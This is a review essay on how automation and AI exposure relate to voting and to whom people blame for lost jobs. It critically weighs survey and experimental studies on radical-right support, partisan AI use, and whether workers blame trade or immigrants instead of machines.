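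In European Social Survey data from 11 countries, support for the radical right rose with the automation risk of people's occupations, but only among those who said they were coping or living comfortably on their present income. People having the most difficulty getting by tended not to vote. Mutz's finding that personal hardship did not predict a move toward Trump fits this pattern.

This affects whom voters blame. A bookkeeper who still has her job has no layoff to explain, but she has noticed that people like her have lost status, and a political party can blame almost anyone for that.

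Kurer's results also make the future of the populist vote less certain than the robot studies might suggest. If populist support fades when people leave routine work, automation could eventually shrink the group it radicalizes. Anelli and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with this, since their score deliberately includes people whom automation has already pushed into other jobs. But it also includes those who stayed, and it can't show which group produced the effect. Kurer's repeated interviews are better suited to telling the two groups apart.

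Far more people gain from digital technology than one would expect from the history of robots and closed plants. Aina Gallego, Kurer and Nikolas Schöll studied these winners. According to Carlo Knotz's *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (2025), their work led researchers to see educated workers as a stabilizing group that benefited from new technology, favored policies that advanced it and voted for mainstream parties, especially conservative ones.

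Knotz doubts that this will last. He used a survey that asked people in 27 countries how likely a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was to replace them within five years. Graduates who thought it likely were more inclined than other graduates to support right-wing populists and less inclined to support the left. Knotz found that only a small part of this pattern arose because people who feel at risk want more generous benefits, which many populist parties now promise.

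However, his data measure how people feel about technology, and those feelings may come from something other than their jobs. A graduate who already distrusts the system may both expect to lose out to machines and dislike the parties in power. In that case, fear of replacement would accompany a populist vote without causing it.

### Why studies of AI exposure disagree

Robots went mostly into factories, whereas AI overlaps most with well-paid office work. Computer programmers and marketing staff now rank among the most exposed workers, and they differ from assembly workers in education, income and the party they usually vote for. So there was little reason to expect the findings on robots to apply to AI, and studies of AI have so far produced inconsistent results.

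*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) combined existing data from Western Europe with original experiments. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. To explain this, Lall observes that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to raise their productivity, and with it their pay and prospects. If they expect to earn more without a matching rise in the risk of losing their jobs, they have less need for a generous welfare state. They also have less reason to back populist right parties, which have increasingly adopted welfare policies.

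*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, which covers 26 European countries, reports nearly the reverse. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right.

Both results could be correct, because exposure to AI can mean several things. Researchers often measure it by counting the tasks that AI could help with. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed one such score, based on whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need additional software. An occupation with ten tasks would score 0.6 if four tasks counted fully, four counted half and two didn't count.

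A lawyer and a call center agent might both get that score. The lawyer may use AI to draft contracts faster and take on more clients, while the agent's employer may use it to answer the calls. Economists call the first case complementarity, because the technology makes the worker more valuable, and the second substitution. A score based only on overlap cannot distinguish them. Lall's argument is about workers who expect complementarity to outweigh substitution, so his results should hold for people in the lawyer's position and might well reverse for people in the agent's.

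Income could be a simpler explanation for part of Lall's result, since exposed workers tend to earn more, and people who earn more tend to oppose redistribution whether or not they use AI. His experiments make his case stronger than a correlation between occupation and party would, but people's expectations about future pay can change faster than their occupations.

The 26-country study scores each occupation by how much its tasks overlap with the capabilities described in AI patents. Those patents may cover systems for inspecting parts or controlling machinery as well as software that writes. The score may therefore give more weight to jobs like those robots took, which would help explain why the study's political result resembles the one for robots. The wider range of countries could also help explain why its result differs from Lall's.

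This study also comes closest to addressing misplaced blame. Its statistical analysis suggests that exposed workers turned to the radical right partly because they wrongly held migration responsible and partly because they trusted politics less. Gallego and Kurer (2022) had warned in a review of earlier research that voters may misjudge what is changing the economy and blame the wrong causes. But the study's analysis only breaks a correlation into parts, so it can't rule out that people who already disliked migration were more common in the exposed occupations.

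The data behind this result come from three rounds of the European Social Survey, with interviews between 2016 and 2022. Knotz's survey ended in November 2022, just before the public release of ChatGPT. Almost none of the respondents in either survey had used generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and code on request, so neither survey can show how people responded to it.

### AI hiring and the Democratic vote

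American evidence from after the release of ChatGPT suggests that AI adoption helps the left. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, used millions of online job advertisements to measure how much the share of local vacancies listing AI skills grew between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Across 2,715 counties, an increase of one standard deviation raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points relative to other counties, and the chance that a county flipped to the Democrats by 6.4 points. Trump won in 2024, so these are gains compared with what Democrats would otherwise have received.

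Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. One is economic voting, in which voters reward the president's party for a good economy. Where that share grew more, moderates reported less unemployment, a better economy and more approval of Joe Biden. Democrats gained the most in Republican strongholds, at about 5 points. The other explanation is that AI jobs attract educated workers, who lean Democratic, to a county. The share of educated residents rose in places that were already strongly Democratic, and Democrats gained about 2 points there.

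These explanations have different implications for future elections. If voters were rewarding the party in the White House, Republicans would benefit from a boom under a Republican president. Antoniades and colleagues acknowledge that the incumbent was "coincidentally" left-wing in the years they studied. If the cause was educated workers moving, that movement should keep helping Democrats in the places that gain those workers, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind, and the places they leave may become more Republican.

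The estimate seems implausibly large. One standard deviation is an increase of only about 0.1 percentage points in AI's share of vacancies, or ten more AI postings per 10,000. In a county with 100,000 voters, that increase would be associated with 3,400 extra Democratic votes. So few postings can't have that effect by themselves, so they must be a proxy for something much broader, such as general prosperity or an influx of graduates. The same analysis also finds that the Democratic margin of victory improves by only half a point, which is hard to reconcile with a 3.4-point gain in vote share.

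The design also has a problem. A standard shift-share measure uses national changes, but the formula that Antoniades and colleagues give uses the county's own change in AI postings. A county that was already becoming richer and more liberal might also have attracted employers who wanted AI skills. They controlled for many local conditions, including earlier exposure to imports and robots, and found no similar effect between 2016 and 2020, when few firms used AI at scale. Those checks help, but they don't fully replace a measure based on changes outside the county.

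The measure tracks the share of a county's job vacancies that call for AI skills, not the number of jobs lost. A county's score rises when employers advertise more of these jobs, but it can also rise when they stop advertising ordinary junior jobs that AI can now do. The study shows how counties voted while AI's share of vacancies was growing, but it can't show how displaced workers would vote. Antoniades and colleagues also expect the political effects to change as firms learn what the technology can do.

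In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings Institution report, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) came closer to measuring what people actually do with AI. They used data from the AI company Anthropic on the tasks people use its model Claude for. They counted uses in which Claude completed a task with little human input twice as much as uses in which a person worked alongside it. They then scored each county by its mix of occupations.

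Of the 100 counties most exposed to AI, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 held three-quarters of the group's population. They include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia ranked in the top 15 for exposure, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were in the middle, and Nevada ranked last of all the states. If AI provokes a backlash, it may therefore begin in different places from the backlash that followed the loss of factory jobs.

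But this shows only who works where. San Francisco voted Democratic long before Claude existed, and Muro and colleagues say they found only a correlation. They expect Democratic areas to become centers of anxiety about AI, which is reasonable if anxiety follows exposure. It may not always do so, since the workers in Lall's study looked forward to higher pay.

These studies measure workers' exposure to AI by what AI could do, what inventors patented, whom employers wanted to hire and what people used a chatbot for. None identifies people who lost their jobs to AI and records how they voted, so it is too early to say that AI pushes voters left or right.

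### Party differences in using and fearing AI

The American map raises the possibility that AI will become a partisan issue, with Democrats adopting it and Republicans holding back. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) examined this using Gallup surveys of about 17,000 American workers from 2024 and 2025. They assigned most self-described independents to a party those workers had named earlier, and excluded people who had only ever been independent.

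Democrats did use AI more than Republicans. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats used it at work at least a few times a week, compared with 9.6% of Republicans. By the end of 2025, the figures were 27.8% and 22.5%. In a revised version of the study, Bloom and Makridis extend the series to the first quarter of 2026, when 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently. Frequent use more than doubled in both parties in under two years, which is another reason to treat voting results from 2024 as evidence from an early stage of AI adoption.

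Very little of the partisan gap in AI use has to do with politics. Democrats are more likely to have degrees and office jobs, and people who have them tend to use AI more. Over the whole period to the end of 2025, Democrats were 4.8 points more likely to be frequent users. Once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education and other personal characteristics, the difference fell to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Among people in similar occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often.

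The pattern was different when Gallup asked respondents how likely technology or AI was to eliminate their own job within five years. In the data through 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised study found a 4.2-point gap in the first quarter of 2026, but it is unclear from the study's summary which party's supporters were more worried.

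Differences in education and occupation seem to explain the gap in use but not this one. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs about AI may be starting to diverge faster than people's circumstances at work. A single quarter of data is weak evidence for a trend, and the gap could close again. If it persists, two people doing the same job with the same software will expect different futures depending on their party, and they may also disagree about who is responsible if the job disappears.

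## Whom do people blame when a machine takes the job?

The best way to test whether people misplace blame would be to follow workers whom a machine had demonstrably replaced and ask them who was responsible. None of the main studies does this. Some compare the opinions of people whose jobs are easier or harder to automate. Others describe a layoff to randomly chosen readers, vary the stated cause, and measure whether the readers' demands change. The comparisons fit the idea that people blame foreigners for job losses caused by machines, but the experiments support it much less.

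### Automation risk and hostility to globalization

Nicole Wu (2021) argues in *Misattributed blame* that American workers threatened by automation direct their anxiety at immigrants and workers abroad. She tested this with the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a nationally representative survey of political opinion.

The survey's job categories were too broad for Wu's purpose, so she used an open question that asked people to describe their work. She matched the descriptions by hand to detailed occupations in the government's classification. For example, she classified people who wrote that they took care of the elderly as personal care aides. If a description fit several occupations, as when a special education teacher did not mention a grade level, she averaged the scores of those occupations. She could classify 2,652 of the 2,701 people who described a current job.

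She then scored each occupation from 0 to 1 for its risk of automation in the coming decades, using Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 estimates. With the help of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne had labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to estimate the probability for the rest. They rated court clerks as far more vulnerable than fashion designers because design takes creativity. They made that judgment before AI systems could produce designs.

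Wu compared these scores with people's answers on whether they favored free trade agreements, whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, and whether the government should discourage companies from replacing American workers with foreign ones. She controlled for education, income, age, gender, party, nationalism and ethnocentrism (a preference for one's own ethnic group). People might also oppose trade simply because it threatens them, so she controlled for how easily their work could move abroad (offshorability) and for import penetration from all countries in their industry. She also controlled for the size of the immigrant population in their congressional district.

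In her table of automation-risk coefficients, a positive number means workers at higher risk were more hostile to globalization. Non-tradable jobs, such as teaching, firefighting and waiting tables, are those that face little foreign competition.

| Opinion | Before most controls | With all controls | With all controls, non-tradable jobs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer immigrants | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
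| Oppose free trade agreements | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Discourage offshoring | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.55 |

The immigration coefficient of 0.46 means that going from no risk of automation to certain automation multiplies the odds of a more restrictive answer by about 1.6. If 40% of workers in perfectly safe jobs wanted fewer immigrants, about 51% of otherwise similar workers in fully automatable jobs would want the same. The trade coefficient of 0.32 means the odds are multiplied by about 1.4, and its margin of error nearly includes zero. These effects are modest, given that they compare the two ends of the risk scale. The immigration effect is about as large as that of moving one and a half steps toward the Republicans on the survey's party scale.

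Wu found no clear link between automation risk and views on offshoring among workers as a whole. She suggests that opinion was too lopsided to reveal one, since 70% of respondents wanted the government to discourage offshoring and only 4% wanted to encourage it. That is plausible, but the result still fits poorly with her theory, because a company that moves its factory to Mexico is the most obvious foreign target to blame for a lost job.

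When the ANES asked respondents at the time to name the country's most important problem, only 3 of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Probably not many people were angry at robots, then, but this does not show that they blamed foreigners for jobs lost to robots. Someone can know that machines replaced factory workers and still think that terrorism or health care matters more.

### What else could explain the correlation

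The ANES did not ask people what they thought threatened their jobs, so Wu had to infer blame from a correlation. A bookkeeper in a highly automatable job may oppose trade agreements without blaming trade for any threat to that job.

Part of the correlation arises because people who do automatable work differ from other workers in other ways. The coefficients for immigration and trade fell by roughly half when Wu added controls. Controls rarely capture every difference between people, so some of the remaining correlation could come from the towns these workers live in or the news they watch.

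Foreign competition may also threaten automatable jobs, in which case opposing trade would be a sensible response. Wu accounts for this by controlling for offshorability and import penetration, but neither was clearly related to any of the three opinions. Either workers' views of trade depend on something other than their exposure to it, or these scores measure exposure poorly.

Wu's analysis of non-tradable jobs is a better check, and her best evidence. Imports pose little direct threat to teachers or firefighters, yet the link with automation risk was at least as strong in these jobs. But the analysis assumes that trade barely affects such workers. A server in a furniture town loses customers when imports force the plant to close, and may also compete with immigrants for restaurant work.

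Insecure workers could also turn against globalization even if they know why their jobs are insecure. People who can't easily change jobs, whom Bisbee and Rosendorff consider most sensitive to import competition, might oppose a trade agreement because they would struggle to recover from another setback, whatever they think caused the last one.

Others may see trade protection as the right remedy whatever the cause of job loss. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) point out that a better safety net could help manufacturing workers whether automation or offshoring mainly threatens their jobs, yet voters care intensely about which is to blame. They attribute this partly to economic nationalism. A nationalist who knows that robots replaced the workers at a local plant might still want tariffs so that the remaining jobs go to Americans.

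Wu also examined people whom automation might already have displaced, using about 990 respondents who were unemployed or had left the labor force. She scored each person's last occupation by how automated it had become. Those from more automated occupations were more opposed to trade and immigration. But among people who still had jobs, those in more automated occupations viewed trade more favorably. This contrast is consistent with automation helping the workers who stayed and hurting those who had to leave. However, the survey does not show why anyone stopped working, and some may have left because of illness or to raise children.

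Wu found that threatened workers were no more likely than others to oppose federal spending on science and technology. More opposition might be expected if they blamed technology, but Wu calls this a crude measure. A cashier, for example, can resent the self-checkout machine and still want the government to pay for cancer research.

These checks make misplaced blame a reasonable explanation for Wu's results, but they can't single it out from insecurity or nationalism.

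### What European workers worry about

Kaihovaara and Im (2020) found a similar pattern in Europe, where people in automatable jobs had more negative attitudes toward migrants. In their data, the effect of automation risk depended on whether the job could also move abroad. Wu looked for the same interaction among Americans and did not find it. The European result is harder to attribute to automation alone, because some of these workers had jobs that could also move abroad.

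*Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) came closer to measuring blame because it used data on what people feared. INAPP, an Italian public research institute, commissioned the survey in 2020, and it included more than 15,000 workers in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how worried they were, for themselves or their country, about technological change, economic globalization and migration.

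Workers whose jobs were one standard deviation more routine were about 0.18 points more worried about migration, but not measurably more worried about technology. People in regions where industry had installed more robots were about 0.20 points more worried about migration, with no clear difference in their worry about technology. This supports the idea of misplaced blame better than Wu's data do, because Buzzelli could compare the two fears directly. However, the effects are small. By comparison, people on the far right were 3.6 points more worried about migration than people on the left.

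Buzzelli's tables also show, however, that people who felt insecure in their jobs were 1.1 points more worried about technology than people who felt secure, but only about 0.6 points more worried about migration. This would be surprising if insecure workers generally mistook the threat from machines for a threat from migrants.

Buzzelli also considered whether routine workers fear migrants because machines might push them into less skilled work and force them to compete with migrants for jobs and public services. If so, the link between automation and fear of migrants should be strongest among people in a weak economic position, so he split the sample by income, education, industry, type of contract and place of residence. The link also appeared among better-placed workers. For routine work, it was about as strong among low earners (0.16 points) as among everyone else (0.17), and Buzzelli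 concluded that competition was unlikely to explain it.

His figures are less decisive than that. The link was stronger for people with temporary or other insecure contracts (0.27) than for permanent employees (0.15). The estimate for regional robots was also several times larger among low earners, though it was too imprecise to be reliable. Practical competition could still explain part of the pattern. People also worry about migration because of crime, housing or culture, so even asking them directly about their fear does not show whom they blame for lost jobs.

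### When people know the cause

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide what participants learn about a job loss. *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (Mutz, 2021) reports two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Mutz found that public discussion in 2018 attributed manufacturing job losses primarily to trade. Whether participants attributed job loss to trade or to automation affected their support for international trade, how upset they were about the loss, and whether they believed tariffs could bring the jobs back. Attributing even a single job loss to trade heightened white Americans' sense of national superiority.

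Mutz's experiments show that people's beliefs about what caused job losses have consequences. Blaming trade still has some basis, because Chinese imports caused a substantial part of the losses.

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, studied what people want the government to do after different kinds of job loss. In 2018, they showed 5,685 Americans a short news story about a garment plant. In six versions, 900 workers were about to lose their jobs because of new technology, falling demand, bad management, outsourcing to France, outsourcing to Cambodia, or outsourcing to Cambodia with a mention of labor abuses there. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no job losses. Participants then chose whether the government should do nothing, help the workers financially, or restrict garment imports.

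In the control group, 9% wanted to restrict imports, compared with an average of 20% across the six stories of job loss. Support for financial help stayed at about 70%, so the increase in support for import restrictions came almost entirely from people who would otherwise have wanted the government to do nothing.

Readers of the technology story also became more likely to want import restrictions, even though they had just read that technology was the cause. Perhaps they chose this remedy because of the options on offer, not because they blamed imports. They could not ask for limits on automation or a penalty for the company. Restricting imports was the only choice for anyone who wanted to save jobs instead of compensating people for losing them.

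Readers' responses also depended on the cause of the job losses. Stories about trade raised support for trade protection two to three times as much as stories about technology or falling demand. When managers were at fault, readers wanted more financial help for the workers but hardly any more protection. Di Tella and Rodrik attribute this to a reluctance to reward bad managers. These differences suggest that readers did not blame foreigners regardless of the facts.

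Even so, changing the foreign country from France to Cambodia raised support for import restrictions by six percentage points, although the workers lost exactly as much in both stories. Participants were younger and more educated than Americans in general, so the public may be more protectionist than these figures suggest.

The psychologists Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020) found more direct signs that automation can turn people against immigrants. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, they reported that Americans and Europeans who worried more about automation also tended to view immigrants more negatively. In an experiment about layoffs, automation led participants to discriminate more against immigrants. These participants knew about the automation and may simply have seen immigrants as rivals for the remaining jobs. That could be unfair to immigrants,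 but it is not a mistake about what eliminated the jobs.

### The same layoff, with and without robots

Di Tella and Rodrik's control group did not read about any job losses, so their results combine people's reactions to a layoff and to its cause. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, separated the two. Her 2,977 participants matched the American population in gender, age, race, income, education and region. They read an article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workforce. One version gave no reason for the layoffs. In another, the reason was that machines would take over part of the production.

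Reading that machines had caused a layoff made almost no difference, on average, to Americans' support for tariffs and limits on immigration. Support for these nationalist policies was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people who read about machines, well within the margin of error. If Americans tended to assume that foreigners were behind a layoff, learning that machines were the cause should have lowered their support. Most readers either had not assumed that foreigners were responsible or supported these policies for reasons unrelated to the layoff.

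Other experiments had similar results. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang in which evidence about automation's threat to jobs did not change people's views on immigration or trade. In a later experiment by Wu, which Ladreit summarizes, reading about automation had no average effect on support for restricting trade or immigration, though Democrats and Republicans responded differently. It also made participants more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology. Di Tella and Rodrik's participants were not offered that option, so their demand for import restrictions may be weak evidence of whom they blamed.

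Ladreit's participants didn't turn against employers either. When the article gave no cause, 84% thought that firms should probably or definitely help the displaced workers, and more than 70% said the same of the government. Naming machines as the cause did not change opinions about firms' duty to help or increase support for taxing or regulating them. About 36% of those given no cause agreed that firms are justified in replacing humans with robots if they get better work at a lower cost, and naming machines raised this by 4 percentage points. Readers became more pessimistic about technology's effect on American jobs, but not on their own. Many of them may have blamed nobody in particular.

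Ladreit's evidence for misplaced blame comes from a smaller group who said they had once lost a job to a robot. Among participants who read the version that gave no cause, this group's support for nationalist policies was 0.41 standard deviations higher than that of the others. Among those who read that machines were the cause, the gap was 0.20 and no longer statistically significant. Ladreit concludes that mistaken beliefs about the cause partly explain why robots have increased hostility to trade and immigration.

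This conclusion has two problems. First, the drop from 0.41 to 0.20 is about as large as its standard error, judging by the figures Ladreit reports, so it could easily be due to chance. In a third group, the gap fell further, to 0.05, but these people had also learned that the World Bank ranked the American government among the most effective in the world, which could have affected their answers. Second, people who say a robot took their job evidently know what happened to them. They could be mistaken only about the layoffs in the article, and it would be odd for them in particular to assume that foreigners were responsible.

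The studies differ in how directly they measure blame and in how well they support the idea that people misplace it. Their data all predate the wide use of AI chatbots, and people may assign blame differently for job losses caused by AI.

| Study | Sample | What it measured | Whom people blamed | Case for misplaced blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | About 1,800 American workers, 2016 | Automation risk and views on trade, immigration and offshoring | Immigrants and trade, by inference; no clear result for offshoring | Suggestive; insecurity or nationalism could also explain it |
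| Kaihovaara and Im | Europeans | Automation risk and attitudes toward migrants | Migrants, by inference | Weak; the effect depended on offshorability |
| Buzzelli | More than 15,000 workers in six European countries, 2020 | Worry about technology, globalization and migration | Migrants, by inference | Suggestive, but insecure workers worried more about technology |
| Mutz | Two experiments, one representative of the United States | Effects of attributing job loss to trade or automation | Mainly trade | Moderate; trade caused part of the loss |
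| Di Tella and Rodrik | 5,685 Americans recruited online, 2018 | Government action people wanted after job losses with different stated causes | No direct measure; demand for protection was highest after outsourcing | Weak; readers knew the cause and responded to it |
| Gamez-Djokic and Waytz | Americans and Europeans, in surveys and experiments | Concern about automation and treatment of immigrants | Immigrants, perhaps as rivals for jobs | Weak; good evidence of hostility, but not of a mistaken cause |
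| Ladreit | 2,977 Americans, 2022 | Policy views after a layoff, with or without machines as the stated cause | Nobody in particular, on average | Mostly against; a possible exception among people who said a robot had replaced them |

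## Why are foreigners blamed more readily than machines?

About forty years ago, the economist James Ingram told a story about an entrepreneur whose factory seemed so advanced that it needed hardly any workers. The public admired it until a journalist discovered that the factory was sending the work abroad and importing the finished goods. The public then condemned the entrepreneur for destroying American jobs, although prices were just as low and the factory had never employed many people. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc retell the story in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* because real voters behave in much the same way.

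Some explanations concern how people think about outsiders and technology, and others concern what politicians and the press tell them. Another possibility is that many voters know automation caused the job losses and have good reasons to ask for a tariff anyway.

### An easy target and a popular machine

When a firm moves a plant to Mexico, Mexican workers gain the jobs that Americans lose. When it installs robots, the gains go mostly to shareholders and customers, who are harder to picture as a rival group. People who already dislike or distrust foreigners therefore find it easy to blame them when jobs move abroad, but have no such group to blame when robots replace workers.

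People may also blame foreigners partly for comfort, to regain a sense of control. If foreigners took a job, a determined government might win it back, whereas nobody could have saved a job that new technology made obsolete.

Americans see automation as harder to stop than foreign competition. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) had 835 Americans read about layoffs at a manufacturing plant. Of those who read that machines were the cause, 49.5% called the layoffs inevitable, compared with 30.3% of those who read that the cause was foreign competition, mainly from China. Only 6% thought the federal government could have prevented the layoffs caused by automation, while 21% thought it could have prevented those caused by trade.

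This fits the idea that people look for a cause they can do something about, but it doesn't show that blame restores a sense of control. Chugunova and colleagues also asked participants how much control they felt they had over their lives and found no difference between the groups. None of the main layoff experiments ran a proper test, which would give some people a chance to blame foreigners and then measure whether they felt more in control.

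There is better evidence that people favor their own group when jobs are scarce. In Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's layoff experiment, participants chose to lay off a greater percentage of immigrants when the company was adopting new technology than when it was restructuring, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*

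People also like technology and tend to think it threatens other people's jobs. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Ladreit found that Americans considered losing a job to a machine no more unfair than losing one for no stated reason.

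These attitudes help explain why so few people are angry at machines, but not why people would be angry at foreigners instead. Someone who feels safe from automation has no job loss of her own to blame on anyone, and may feel just as safe from imports.

### Who people think is losing

Baccini and colleagues argue that people judge an economic change by which groups they think gain and lose from it. In the winter of 2021–22, they asked 3,505 American adults to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees because it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt.

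Participants then rated what kind of leader would best prevent such layoffs. To score radical leadership, the researchers averaged the ratings for three traits: accepting that force is sometimes necessary, not feeling constrained by rules, and helping local constituents even if that upsets the rest of the country.

The bankruptcy group's average score was 5.0 out of 10. Offshoring raised it by about 0.2 points, which is a small effect, though participants had read only one sentence about the cause. Automation made no clear difference. Participants were still more likely to say that leaders should prevent layoffs caused by technology than layoffs caused by bankruptcy, although offshoring had about twice the effect.

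Participants also guessed how many of the 1,000 workers were non-white. When the company was moving abroad, white participants guessed about 56 fewer than other participants, after accounting for other characteristics. Those who pictured more white victims also reacted more strongly to offshoring. Someone who guessed 200 non-white workers raised their score for radical leadership by about 0.4 points more than someone who guessed 600.

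Baccini and colleagues conclude that offshoring sets groups against each other in a way that automation doesn't, but their evidence for that contrast is weaker than their evidence about offshoring itself. White participants also guessed 50 fewer non-white workers when technology was the cause, almost the same gap as for offshoring. The link between these guesses and support for radical leaders was weaker for automation, but judging by the standard errors, the difference could be due to chance. The guesses may also reflect other attitudes, since participants who were more nationalist tended to picture more white victims.

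Their analysis of national election surveys from 1996 to 2016 gives some further support. In counties with many layoffs, white workers whose jobs could move abroad distrusted government more, while those whose jobs could be automated distrusted it less, if anything. Non-white workers did not show this contrast. However, the data do not record why the layoffs happened.

### Who supplies the explanation

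Most people learn why a plant closed from the company, the union, politicians or the news, all of which have their own reasons for blaming one cause over another. Politicians who blame imports or immigrants can promise a tariff or a wall. It is harder to win support for restricting automation because that sounds like opposition to progress. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that at least 528 of Donald Trump's tweets up to April 2020 used the words "trade" or "tariff", while 29 mentioned automation, robots or technology.

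Offshoring also makes a better news story than automation. The furnace maker Carrier's plan to move production from Indianapolis to Mexico and cut 1,400 American jobs became a theme of Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2021, the grocery chain Kroger opened a warehouse in Monroe, Ohio, where more than a thousand robots packed orders. The grocery workers' union complained, but Ohio's politicians did not take up the cause. The jobs that the robots made unnecessary had never existed, so there was no factory closure to film.

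Television advertising shows a similar pattern. Chugunova and colleagues found that presidential campaigns ran fewer and cheaper ads in areas more exposed to robots. Ads there were more likely to mention jobs together with trade or China, and less likely to mention jobs without either. The database had no category for automation, so the study couldn't measure how often ads blamed machines.

Those voters also became less likely to vote. Turnout fell in places more exposed to robots but not in places more exposed to Chinese imports. Chugunova and colleagues suggest that people see less point in voting if they think the government can't help, which gives parties less reason to address their problems. That could keep automation out of politics without anyone trying to deceive voters.

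Ads and tweets show what politicians said, but not whether voters believed it. In *Framing Layoffs*, Brutger and Guisinger tested how the explanation given for layoffs affects whom people blame. In the summer of 2020, they showed almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada a news report about the GM plant closures described earlier. A control group read only the basic facts. The others also read one of four explanations taken from real coverage: buyers were abandoning traditional cars, tariffs on steel and aluminum had raised costs, lower tariffs had let in more foreign cars, or the pandemic had reduced demand.

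Participants then chose whether to blame the plant closures on failed government policies, failed management at GM, or other reasons. In the control group, 41% blamed GM, 32% blamed the government and 27% chose other reasons. The story about costly tariffs raised the share blaming the government by 27 percentage points and lowered the share blaming GM by 18. The story about lower tariffs and foreign competition raised the government's share by 16 points and lowered GM's by 7.

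So people blamed the government more whether they read that tariffs were too high or too low. The pandemic story lowered blame on GM by 12 points without raising blame on the government. Only the story about changing tastes had no clear effect on blame on GM. People seem willing to excuse a company once they hear a plausible reason for its decision, and to blame the government if that reason involves a policy.

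The experiment shows that stories can easily change whom people blame, which must be true if the press turns anger at machines into anger at foreigners. It can't show that the press does this, because participants could not choose foreigners or machines and none of the stories involved robots replacing workers. The stories had much less effect on opinions about policy. Support for freer trade rose by about 5% after the story about costly tariffs and fell by about 3% after the one about foreign competition, while support for retraining and unemployment benefits didn't change. Brutger and Guisinger think that repeated exposure might have a larger effect, but they did not test this.

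### A nationalist's choice of remedy

Chaudoin and Mangini accept that politicians spread these messages but argue that a message succeeds only if voters are ready for it. Their model explains why voters might prefer the message about trade, without assuming that anyone is wrong about what caused the job losses.

Suppose two groups each have an income of 10. Automation or offshoring raises the winners' income by 12.5 and lowers the losers' by 2.5, so the country gains 10 overall. To help the losers, the government can restrict the change with a tariff or a limit on automation, or it can tax the winners to compensate the losers.

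A restriction shrinks the gains and the losses together. If it reduces the change by 40%, the losers get back 1 and the winners give up 5. Compensation loses some money to administration and weaker incentives, but it costs the winners less at first. With the values from Chaudoin and Mangini's numerical example, the winners give up about 1.7 for the losers to receive 1. The waste grows as the payments get larger.

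A voter who cares only about incomes, whom Chaudoin and Mangini call a cosmopolitan, will therefore choose compensation first. She will add restrictions only if the payments become so large that they waste as much as restrictions would. Her choice is the same whether machines or foreign workers caused the losses.

An economic nationalist also wants her country to make more of its own goods and depend less on imports. A tariff serves that aim, so she wants more restriction than the cosmopolitan does, and less compensation because the tariff also saves some jobs. Her preferences reverse for automation if her country leads in the technology, even though she knows the cause of the job losses in both cases. Limiting automation would weaken an export industry, so she prefers to allow it and compensate the people it replaces.

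If this is right, people should become more willing to restrict automation when the technology is foreign. Chaudoin and Mangini tested this in the fall of 2020 with 3,154 Americans, who read about layoffs at a GM plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, GM was moving the jobs abroad, moving them to another state, replacing workers with American technology, or replacing them with foreign technology. The story about American technology included a picture of the headquarters of Cisco, an American technology company, and the one about foreign technology showed the headquarters of Alibaba, a Chinese one.

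Participants rated their agreement with three policies from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculated each policy's share of a person's total, because the model is about the balance between remedies, not how much people want overall. These are the estimated average shares for October participants. The September results were similar.

| Cause of the layoffs | Limits on automation | Tariffs on cars | Unemployment benefits |
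|---|---|---|---|
| American technology | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign technology | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |
| Jobs moved to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |

Most of the differences went in the direction Chaudoin and Mangini expected. Foreign technology made people put more weight on limiting automation and less on benefits. Moving jobs abroad also reduced the weight on benefits and increased the weight on tariffs, though the increase was only borderline significant. But the differences are at most about three points, far too small to explain why politicians talk about trade so much more than automation. They may be small partly because only 63% of participants could correctly identify the cause at the end of the survey.

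The results could also reflect hostility to foreigners rather than economic nationalism. Someone who simply dislikes China might want to restrict Alibaba's technology without caring about exports or self-sufficiency. The main test compares the four stories, not nationalists with cosmopolitans, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

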